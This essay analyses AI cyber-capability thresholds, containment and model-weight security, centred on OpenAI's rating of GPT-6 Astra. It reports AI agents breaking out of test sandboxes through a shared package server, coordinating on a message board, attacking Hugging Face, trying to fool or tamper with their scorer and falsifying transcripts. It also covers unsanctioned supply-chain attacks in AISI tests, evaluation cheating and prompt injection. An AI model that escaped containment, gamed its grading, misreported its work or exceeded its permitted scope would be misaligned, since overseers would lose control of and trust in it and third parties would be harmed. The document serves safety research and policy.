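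OpenAI ran another test, Sandbox Bench, on the kinds of software that its own systems use to run code, read files and filter outgoing traffic. Astra broke 10 of the 22 targets, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Other layers of protection normally surround this kind of software, so breaking it falls far short of controlling a critical system. But the results show that Astra can also find zero-days outside browsers and kernels.

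OpenAI also commissioned tests from Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' cyber capabilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
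| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Astra's successes included zero-days in a widely used database, a browser engine and an up-to-date mobile device. The browser exploit would not have compromised a normal installation, because Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox. The mobile flaw only let an app that could already read text messages change or delete them. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

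### Which Critical condition Astra meets

This evidence mainly supports the exploit condition. OpenAI hasn't explicitly said which condition its finding meets, but its plain-language explanation closely follows that one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra can discover unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and attack them in new ways, "without a person guiding each step". This wording is slightly looser than the definition, because it would allow a person to guide some steps, whereas the definition rules out human intervention. It also omits the words "critical systems" and "all severity levels".

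Astra clearly meets some parts of the exploit condition, since it found zero-days and built working exploits without technical help from the experts. The evidence for "many hardened" systems is weaker. OpenAI has published two expert-led successes against hardened products, and its wording suggests there may have been other targets. It hasn't given the total number of targets, so nobody outside the company can calculate a success rate. Irregular tested far more targets and found no success against fully hardened ones.

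Several differences could explain the gap between the two sets of results. In the expert-led tests, Astra had the source code, up to 64 helper agents and more than a day. Some of Irregular's targets may have been harder, or the two organisations may mean different things by "hardened". On balance, the designation looks reasonable, because a browser and a kernel are very different software, and a model that can defeat both without help can probably defeat others. But this inference rests on a small sample, and a stricter evaluator could have waited for more evidence.

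In September, there was less evidence that Astra met the attack condition. Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and carry out a long operation and recover from setbacks. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of its ten scenarios, with an average success rate of 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results don't establish that Astra can use a novel strategy against a hardened organisation. In December, Astra provided stronger evidence by succeeding on AISI's Zero Energy range. It was given only a goal, though it faced no human defenders.

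Neither condition mentions stealth, so a model could be Critical under OpenAI's definition and still set off alarms in almost any well-monitored network. Astra averaged 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks, almost the same as its predecessor's 51%, while its other scores rose. Leaving stealth out makes sense for the exploit condition, since a person or another program can take a finished exploit and use it quietly, but a complete attack could fail if it is noticed.

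### Hard cases

A model that can reliably defeat one popular browser and nothing else doesn't meet the Critical exploit condition, because one browser isn't "many" systems, though the model would almost certainly be High. Exploiting many flaws in the same system doesn't change this. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948 Linux kernel flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, but all of them are in one system.

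Yet a browser or kernel may run on a great many machines, including those of hospitals, banks and power companies. If "many systems" means many installations, a model that can exploit only one browser might qualify. The framework doesn't settle which reading is right. Counting products is a better way to measure how general a model's skill is, but the possible damage depends more on the number of installations. For a developer's own security, the ability to exploit even one product is a threat if the developer's sandboxes depend on that product.

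It is also unclear how to classify a model that needs one human hint. Read literally, "without human intervention" excludes it from the exploit condition, and "only a high level desired goal" excludes it from the attack condition. But OpenAI counted Astra's eventual browser exploit as autonomous, even though its experts had told the model something it hadn't worked out for itself, that its first exploit had worked on the wrong build. That seems fair, because the experts corrected the test and left the research to the model. If they had told it which part of the browser to examine, they would have been helping with the research, and the success would be harder to call autonomous.

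How much a hint should count depends on the threat. A government that stole the weights would have its own experts to supply hints, so the model would be nearly as dangerous in its hands as a fully autonomous one. An agent trying to escape a sandbox would have no human expert to help it, though it might find the missing idea by retrying many times or consulting other agents. The autonomy requirement therefore suits decisions about containment better than decisions about weight security. A developer that relied on the Critical label for both could protect its weights too weakly.

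The third case is a specialised variant of a model that already has a rating. If OpenAI has found that a model is below High, its framework ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for versions made by further training or compression, unless OpenAI has reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. This exemption doesn't cover variants of a High model. The framework also requires assessment of updates whose capability has risen unexpectedly, and a model trained specifically for hacking is an obvious candidate for assessment.

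OpenAI gave its two cyber models different ratings. GPT-5.6 Cyber stayed at High, like the general model it came from. CNA reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical when it released the model to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November. A lower rating would have been hard to defend, because GPT-6 Cyber comes from Astra and performs better than Astra on cyber tests.

A general model might fall just short of Critical while its cyber variant reaches it. Rating each model separately makes sense for release, because customers get one variant or the other. It makes less sense for security, because someone who steals the general model's weights might be able to repeat the specialised training. For weight security, a developer could reasonably give the general model the rating of its strongest likely variant. OpenAI's framework comes close to this by requiring tests to include further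 training if the company plans to publish the weights, and theft would give a hostile party the same access.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind treat cyber capability

OpenAI's main competitors have set their thresholds differently. Anthropic's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had no formal threshold for cyber operations in the version that applied for most of 2025. It listed them as a capability that needed further investigation and might require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's higher security standard, which protects weights against theft, applied to models with certain abilities in weapons development or AI research. Cyber skills did not trigger that standard, though a model with dangerous cyber skills could still get the protection because of its abilities in biology. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, so these rules may no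 longer apply.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a cyber threshold. A model reached it if it could give attackers enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. This covers the case that worried OpenAI's critic, in which a model helps human attackers a great deal without automating anything. For models at the threshold, the framework recommended the second of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Google DeepMind revises the framework regularly, so later versions may differ.

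These 2025 texts differ most in what a model's cyber skill requires the company to do before release. Google DeepMind linked cyber skill to protecting the model's weights, which is useful during development but doesn't keep an agent contained. Anthropic's policy made no formal link. OpenAI required security controls while developing a High model, and it required a halt to developing a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's requirements for development were the strictest, but its definition of Critical was also the hardest for a model to meet.

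All three companies can change their own thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework on 18 August, between its first warning about Astra and the formal designation. OpenAI still applied the existing Critical definition in September. If it had changed the definition while deciding whether a model met it, the result would have been very hard to trust.

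### Declaring a level too late or too early

If a developer declares a level too late, a dangerous model is held in the meantime under protections meant for a weaker one. Some delay is almost unavoidable, because tests can show that a checkpoint has a capability but not when training produced it. The consequences of that delay may be permanent. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes when a company keeps control of its model, because it can withdraw the model after the first clear misuse. That argument has some force for released models, but it fails for stolen weights, which the developer can't withdraw. Withdrawal also does little for a company whose systems an escaped agent has already attacked.

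A threshold set too high has the same effect as a late declaration. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from models without a Critical designation, since Astra, the first model OpenAI designated as Critical, wasn't involved. Whether or not those models should have been designated Critical, a developer can't assume that ordinary containment is enough for every model below that level.

Declaring a level too early causes different problems, such as delayed research. OpenAI applied its strictest security to all work involving Astra while it still said only that the model "may" be Critical. Eleven days after the first announcement, a significant number of Astra's research tasks were still waiting to move to more secure systems. One of the worst side effects of strict rules is that they can delay the research that would make the model safer. OpenAI limited this by moving safety and alignment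 work first.

Restricting a model's cyber features also hinders defenders. Axios reports that OpenAI acknowledged that limits on Astra's features would prevent some legitimate work by businesses and government agencies. This harm comes mainly from restrictions at release. Better isolation during training doesn't stop a customer from repairing software, though it may delay the model the customer is waiting for.

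It can be right to strengthen security before the evidence of a capability is conclusive. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the capability, *L* the loss that stronger security would prevent if it does, and *C* the cost of that security while testing continues. Strengthening security is worthwhile when *pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*. If the avoidable loss is 20 times the cost, a 5% chance is enough. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has a reliable estimate of *L*. But waiting until *p* is close to 1 makes sense only if the security costs almost as much as the harm it would prevent, which seems unlikely for an attack that meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

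Acting early also makes sense because the developer can relax the controls if later tests show they aren't needed, but it can't undo a theft. Astra's uncertain period lasted 25 days. If the model had turned out to be High, OpenAI would have worked under stricter controls than necessary for that time and could then have resumed its earlier practice.

The strongest objection is that "cannot rule out" might apply to every new frontier model. If uncertainty alone were enough to trigger the strictest rules, those rules would become permanent and the capability levels would no longer distinguish between models. Staff might also take a warning less seriously after hearing it about several models that proved less capable than feared.

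The phrase therefore needs some positive evidence behind it. OpenAI had such evidence on 7 August, because Astra had performed strongly enough in preliminary tests to make Critical capability plausible. A workable rule could require either success on tasks close to the threshold, or a saturated test together with a clear improvement over a model already rated High. It could also set a deadline for the developer to finish the deeper tests, so that a provisional status doesn't last for months.

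OpenAI effectively used two standards of proof for Astra. It tightened internal security when Critical capability became plausible, and designated the model Critical when it believed the evidence met the definition. For example, it extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools as soon as it suspected Critical capability, without waiting for the September decision. This division is sensible because security staff need an early warning, while customers and governments need a label that reflects what the model has been shown to do.

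## Why a model's cyber skill bears on its developer's own systems

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity, but only the cyber skill can weaken the company's own safeguards. A model that can find and exploit software flaws may be able to defeat a sandbox, a login system and an encrypted disk. Dangerous biological knowledge is no use against these, and a model that has it must pass it to someone with a laboratory before that knowledge can hurt anyone.

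### The argument

The case for tying a developer's security to its models' cyber skill runs as follows:

1. Cyber skill works on the barriers that protect against every other risk from the model.
2. A barrier is secure only against attackers up to some level of skill.
3. A model in development may act as an attacker on the systems around it.
4. So the security of those systems has to rise with the skill of the most capable model running inside them.

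Most safeguards on a dangerous model are software. Filters block requests for help with weapons, access rights determine who can open a checkpoint, and logs record what an agent did so that investigators can review it. An agent that broke into a developer's checkpoint storage would also defeat the protection against biological misuse, since anyone who got the weights could retrain the model to answer every question. Refusal training is a partial exception, because it changes the weights and doesn't depend on a server.

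A network's security depends on the attacker. On AISI's Zero Energy range, both Astra models got into a network that kept out GPT-5.6 Sol. If Zero Energy had been a developer's test environment, a security review that used GPT-5.6 Sol as the attacker would have passed it. Help Net Security reports that the Astra models devised new techniques and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

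One way a model can come to act as an attacker is by pursuing a goal in a misaligned way. Even without hostility towards anyone, an agent may treat a security barrier as just another obstacle to finishing its task. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Every model that AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

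An agent can also be hijacked through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. About one attack in 480 still worked, and a busy agent may read thousands of pages. OpenAI had also trained Astra against an automated attacker similar to the one used in these tests, so unfamiliar attacks might succeed more often. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI's alignment researchers have published evidence that models will pass on prompt injections that copy themselves from one agent to another. Nobody has yet seen such an attack outside research.

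An employee, or a thief with an employee's login, could also tell a perfectly obedient agent to attack the company's systems. This would be easiest with the version used in capability testing, which refuses fewer requests.

In an unchanged environment, these risks grow as models become more capable, even if the stronger models misbehave no more often. Suppose a developer runs *N* agents, each with a probability *q* of turning against its environment by any of these routes and a probability *s* of succeeding if it does. The expected number of breaches is *Nqs*. To use invented numbers, with 10,000 agents, a *q* of one in 1,000 and an *s* of one in 100, the developer should expect 0.1 breaches. If a more capable model raises *s* to one in two, the developer should expect five.

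The formula applies to models that run with tools. A checkpoint in storage can't attack anything, although a more skilled model is more valuable to a thief.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran the ExploitGym benchmark on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of comparable size that the company never intended to release. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. To measure the models' maximum capability, OpenAI ran both without the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products.

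Each agent had its own sandbox, and OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from one another. None had direct access to the internet. They all installed software through one shared server inside OpenAI, which fetched packages for them. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that agents had been trying to get past that server since May.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training, stuck on an impossible task, tries to reach the internet through the package server and fails. |
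| 26 May | By this date, agents in training have reached the internet through the server. An internal team notices some of the activity. |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator rights over the server. A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–7 July | The agents' traffic makes the server unavailable. OpenAI finds the compromise, takes the server offline, blocks the openings it has found and resumes cyber testing. |
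| 8–9 July | Agents start a new message board and reach the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. |
| 19–21 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads the company to its agents. It informs Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later. |

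Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

OpenAI brought in two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a group that works on AI safety, to study what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

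After the attack, Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from a single weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process data for Hugging Face's service and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI calculates that the agents got from one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

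Cooperation made the agents more dangerous than a test of any one of them would suggest. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones its members couldn't have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the others information. Once one agent had found a way through a barrier, others could repeat it with much less skill. One success can therefore raise the probability *s* for every agent that learns of it, so *s* is not fixed for each run.

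### What the agents wanted

At first, the agents seemed to be looking for answers to ExploitGym. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for material that would help them pass it, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's analysis and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had little need to steal answers, because within hours of starting the message board they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, so they spent most of their effort on ways to fool the scorer or tamper with it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer didn't include that check.

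OpenAI's own report, published the same day, still describes the agents as looking for solutions online. The investigators' explanation seems better because it accounts for why the agents kept going after they had the flags. But the investigators worked at OpenAI for only six days and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say any removal important to their conclusions is marked in the text.

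A developer can deal with an agent that looks for the answers by putting them out of reach. But an agent that tries to influence its own score may attack the test environment, including the records people use to supervise it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both findings may be correct if the two teams examined different records, but a developer needs to know which of its records an agent can alter.

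The tasks contributed to the problem. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks are 22% of the benchmark but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could work longer were also more likely to join the board.

Fixing broken tasks would help, but a developer can't remove this pressure altogether. Very hard tasks, generous budgets and reduced refusals were among the conditions that led the agents to attack, and good elicitation needs all three.

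### The protections that failed

Several protections failed in the two weeks from 26 June, and others failed when agents attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

| Protection | What it should have ensured | How it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | No route from the sandbox to the internet | OpenAI blocked direct connections but left an indirect route through the package server. |
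| Separation of agents | No contact between runs | All the runs shared one server, which the agents used to exchange messages. |
| Limited access rights | A login gives its holder only the access they need | Agents turned a login for installing packages into administrator rights. |
| Sandbox | An agent can't control the machine around it | Two agents gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. |
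| Response to alerts | Staff stop a run that attacks the infrastructure | Staff traced the June alert to the right test but let it continue. |
| Recovery after a breach | Stolen access stops working | Agents used secrets left in storage to regain administrator rights on 19 July. |
| Patching | Staff fix known flaws quickly | A publicly known operating-system flaw was still open on 19 July. |

Too many of these protections depended on the package server. Three independent barriers that each stop 90% of attempts let through one attempt in 1,000. If all three depend on the same server and always fail together, they let through one in ten. OpenAI drew a similar lesson and now says each security goal needs several overlapping protections that don't rely on one another.

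The incident fits the argument well. The agents attacked the barriers around them, no outsider had told them to, and OpenAI had designed those barriers according to its "understanding of the threat at the time". But nobody ran a weaker model in the same environment, so we don't know whether one would have failed. The research model was responsible for most of the attack, although it is comparable in size to GPT-5.6 Sol. It had extra training in persistence and cooperation, and a developer that set its security by scores on short cyber tasks alone could miss the effect of that training.

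### Incidents elsewhere

Less than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, agents that AISI was testing also acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures imply that about one in five Mythos 5 runs included an unsanctioned action, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

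AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the models' cyber filters. The agents didn't break out of AISI's sandbox or try to. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. General security monitoring raised an alert three days after the behaviour began, and AISI stopped every run within an hour.

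OpenAI says the test instructions listed the networks agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds, but didn't explain how agents could use the internet. Clearer instructions might have helped. AISI puts more weight on its own decision to allow open internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. This could happen without any of AISI's barriers failing, because a previously reasonable arrangement was no longer reasonable for the newer models.

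On 4 August, AISI and another outside tester reported attacks on third parties, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed a similar problem in late July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems after a configuration mistake left another company's test environment connected to the internet. Green mentions a milder case at Google, in which Gemini attacked some websites.

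AISI chose to leave the boundary open, it was open by mistake in Anthropic's tests, and at OpenAI it was closed until agents broke through it. The agents needed much cyber skill to reach the outside world only at OpenAI. In the other two cases, their skill mattered after they reached it. As models improve, a developer should therefore reconsider what access it grants as well as how strong its sandboxes are.

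These cases don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. AISI found no clear sign of it outside testing, and the tested models lacked safeguards that customers' versions have. But developers' own tests also run without those safeguards.

### Whether ordinary failures explain the incident

Critics can reasonably say that OpenAI's problem was poor security work and had little to do with an unusually capable model. Green criticizes the security team's performance. Staff saw an agent using the message board in late May and took no action. When the server crashed in July, they rebuilt it without fixing an operating-system flaw that had been public for weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded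 sooner to some early signals.

OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents had the message board and unintended internet access. The company later reviewed one of the training runs and found that the model's unauthorised probing of its environment had increased, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. When OpenAI blocked the message board, agents built another within days. A faster response to the missed signs in May might therefore have produced a better-behaved model as well as a safer server.

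The late patch explains much less. Agents used the known flaw on 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and OpenAI says this activity played no part in that attack. The openings that agents used to reach the internet in July were previously unknown, so no patching schedule could have closed them.

Companies have always had forgotten passwords, overly broad access rights and old software, and many of these faults never cause harm because no capable attacker finds them. If OpenAI had run a model with little cyber skill on the same badly protected server, it would probably just have failed a lot of tasks. The attack probably required both weak security and a strong model, so evidence that one contributed doesn't rule out the other.

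A capable model also makes the same mistake more damaging. Investigating an alert the next morning may be quick enough for a human intruder who works slowly and carefully, but it is too slow for hundreds of agents that can take over several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI adds that small, unrelated changes to a system can accidentally open a security gap, which a group of agents may find at machine speed.

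Later events support this answer to the critics. By September OpenAI had strengthened its network controls, yet Green reports that an agent in training still reached a chatbot outside the company. A company that leaves a gap open after spending weeks closing others has to plan on having gaps, and its safety depends partly on whether its models can find them. That holds even if critics are right to call this one more ordinary gap, as they may be.

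As the critics argue, a security requirement that rises with capability should cover how quickly staff respond to an alert and who has the authority to stop a test. Stronger sandboxes do little good if staff can see an attack and still let it run.

### Capability or propensity

Another objection is that, although dangerous models need strong containment, a model's danger depends on its propensity, meaning what it tends to do. On this view, a model that is excellent at hacking but never leaves its assigned task needs less containment than a mediocre hacker that constantly tries to escape. A developer that sets security by capability would therefore spend heavily on containing obedient models.

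OpenAI has evidence that a model's propensity to misbehave can fall while its capability rises. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a honeypot test, which gives a model a chance to misbehave and records whether it does. The test gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment and checked whether they tried to compromise the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, tried in 56% of tests. According to OpenAI, Astra never tried and still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

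AISI tested some of the same models and found the reverse. It switched off their cyber filters and put them in a simulation with no connection to live systems, where they had permission to attack some targets but not others. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (inserting malicious code into software that other people use), although nobody had asked for one and the software was outside the permitted scope. Help Net Security reports rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5.

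| | OpenAI's honeypot | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned work | The hardest ExploitGym tasks | A security test with a limited scope |
| Prohibited target | Security infrastructure around the test | Third-party software on a simulated internet |
| What counts | An attempt | A completed attack |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

The results don't contradict each other. The most important difference is that AISI counted only completed attacks, so Astra's 29.2% reflects its skill as well as its willingness to attack. If GPT-5.6 Sol had tried as often as Astra but succeeded only about a fifth as often, the two models would have produced these results. AISI does say that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned activities more often than the older models, which suggests that skill isn't the whole explanation.

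The tests also gave Astra different ways to go wrong. OpenAI modelled its honeypot on an incident that it was working hard to prevent from happening again, and it had focused Astra's training on respecting security restrictions. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised it to clarify how the honeypot relates to that training and to add that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. AISI also drew on past incidents for its simulation, but Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra received a summary of earlier failed attempts before it proposed the unauthorised attack, so the permitted routes already seemed not to work.

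In the simulation, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Asking first is an improvement, but it offers protection only if a person reads the request and can refuse it.

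AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results. Astra may have attacked more freely because it recognised that the environment was simulated. The same awareness could have made it behave better in OpenAI's honeypot, if it recognised that its conduct was being tested.

These results make propensity a poor basis for the minimum level of security. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 56% of honeypot tests but in one run in 35 in AISI's July incident. The measures differ, but the spread suggests that the setting matters a lot. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That benefits customers, but it also means that a reassuring result under one set of instructions may not hold when researchers change them, as they often do during development. Training also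 changes the tendency, as the research model's increased probing showed.

Testing can also miss rare misbehaviour, so no number of well-behaved runs can prove that a model will always behave well, whereas one success is enough to prove a capability. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, a test of 300 runs has about a 74% chance of finding nothing. A developer that then launches 10,000 agents should expect about ten of them to misbehave, and the Hugging Face incident showed that a few agents can recruit many others.

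An improvement in behaviour can also be too small to offset an increase in skill. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. However, Astra broke ten times as many targets as Sol on Sandbox Bench. If those ratios carried over to real development work, which is a large assumption, *q* would halve and *s* would rise tenfold. The developer would then expect about five times as many breaches from Astra as from Sol.

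A model's tendency to behave well also does not protect against misuse by other people. An insider can misuse a model that follows instructions, and a hijacker needs the model to follow only one malicious instruction. A thief can retrain stolen weights until the model's original tendencies no longer matter.

A model's propensity to misbehave should still affect security, but mostly as a reason to tighten it. If a model tries to escape during a test, the developer should restrict it further, whatever its capability level, because the attempt is direct evidence of a problem. The developer can reasonably give a well-behaved model more varied work and wider access, as long as the environment would still contain it if the test had been wrong. After its own incident, AISI similarly concluded that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

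## Protecting model weights from theft

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without the protections its developer built around it. When customers use a model on OpenAI's servers, filters check their requests, monitors can interrupt an agent partway through a task, and staff can close an account. None of these protections apply once the weights are on someone else's hardware, where the thief can also train away the model's refusals.

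Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the model's architecture (the structure of the network that uses the weights), but may be able to infer it from the weights.

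A thief who stole an early chatbot's weights gained little that a paying customer didn't already have. Developers withhold more of a model's abilities from customers when it is skilled at hacking, so a thief gains more by stealing its weights. GPT-5.5 could solve ExploitGym tasks only with OpenAI's safety filters off, so a thief would have a far more dangerous tool than a customer. The thief could also use the stolen model to attack the developer and steal its next model.

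### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and senior staff from frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. These range from purely digital attacks, such as cracking passwords, to bribery and armed break-ins. RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each being the security needed to stop one class. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to a scenario about AI in 2027, has a table of the classes with their budgets and team sizes.

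| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources | Main controls it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Up to $1,000, several days | Access limits and logs, multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000, several weeks | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
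| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million, several months, about 10 professionals | Far fewer people with access, software that makes copying hard, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Up to $10 million, a year, about 100 people | Hardware limits on outgoing data, weights encrypted even in use, four independent layers |
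| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion, several years, about 1,000 people | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the controls of the levels below it. RAND meant the levels to apply wherever a company keeps or runs its weights, including during training and research.

Most people who work with a model never need to read the raw weights, and SL3 relies heavily on this. A researcher can send the model a question or start a training job through a program that returns the results but doesn't allow anyone to download the weights. This limits what a dishonest employee can take, and it equally limits a hacker using an employee's stolen login.

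The limits on outgoing data at SL4 work because the weight files are so large. If the weights take up *S* bytes and the system lets out at most *r* bytes per second, copying them takes at least *S*/*r* seconds. Dean's example is a theft of two terabytes in a month, which requires an average of about 0.8 megabytes per second, slower than many home internet connections. A limit of a tenth of that rate would stretch the same theft to about ten months, giving the security team much longer to notice it.

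Some of RAND's experts thought limits on outbound data were extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. A company has to send out a lot of data to answer millions of customers, but an unreleased model has no customers, so a tight limit should be easier to accept during development than after release.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some believed that the SL3 controls would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. RAND offers its lists as a starting point for security teams, so a company could implement every control on a list and still have a gap that a thief could use, and excellent protection against hackers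 wouldn't make up for poor protection against bribery.

### Work on the fifth level

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing products. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give a first draft of how a company could achieve it. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. Security leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, though this doesn't commit their companies to adopting it.

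The draft would put model development on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the machines that handle the weights sit in "weight enclaves", which run only code the company has tested and signed. Each enclave occupies a single site, and a physical limit on its outgoing data is meant to prevent theft even if every other protection fails. Larger transfers must go on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, which would be a serious drawback for a frontier developer.

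Some of the necessary hardware doesn't exist yet. The draft calls for AI chips that can keep the weights secret even from the computer that houses them, but NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on that computer's processor for part of this protection. Chip makers also don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. Because new chips and secure buildings take years to build, the task force wants the groundwork finished by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

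According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, companies on their present course will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. SL5 may therefore come too late for the models that need it most.

Even if a model's weights were perfectly secure, someone who learned how it was made might be able to build a similar one, given enough computing power. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) therefore proposes five matching levels for protecting research ideas and lists 44 ways to steal them. Ideas are harder to guard than weights because someone can reveal one in a short conversation, which limits on network traffic can't prevent.

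### Where the laboratories stand

Outsiders have only rough estimates of how secure the leading companies are. Dean judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL2 in December 2024, while Google might have reached SL3. His main reason was insider risk, since he assumed that about 1,000 employees at the leading companies worked with the weights in their daily research. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, describes frontier companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3 but doesn't cite evidence for this overall rating.

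This rating may be generous. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although this is becoming less common. RAND's SL2 already requires companies to keep weights exclusively on servers, so a laboratory that allows copies on laptops would not meet that requirement, however secure its data centres are.

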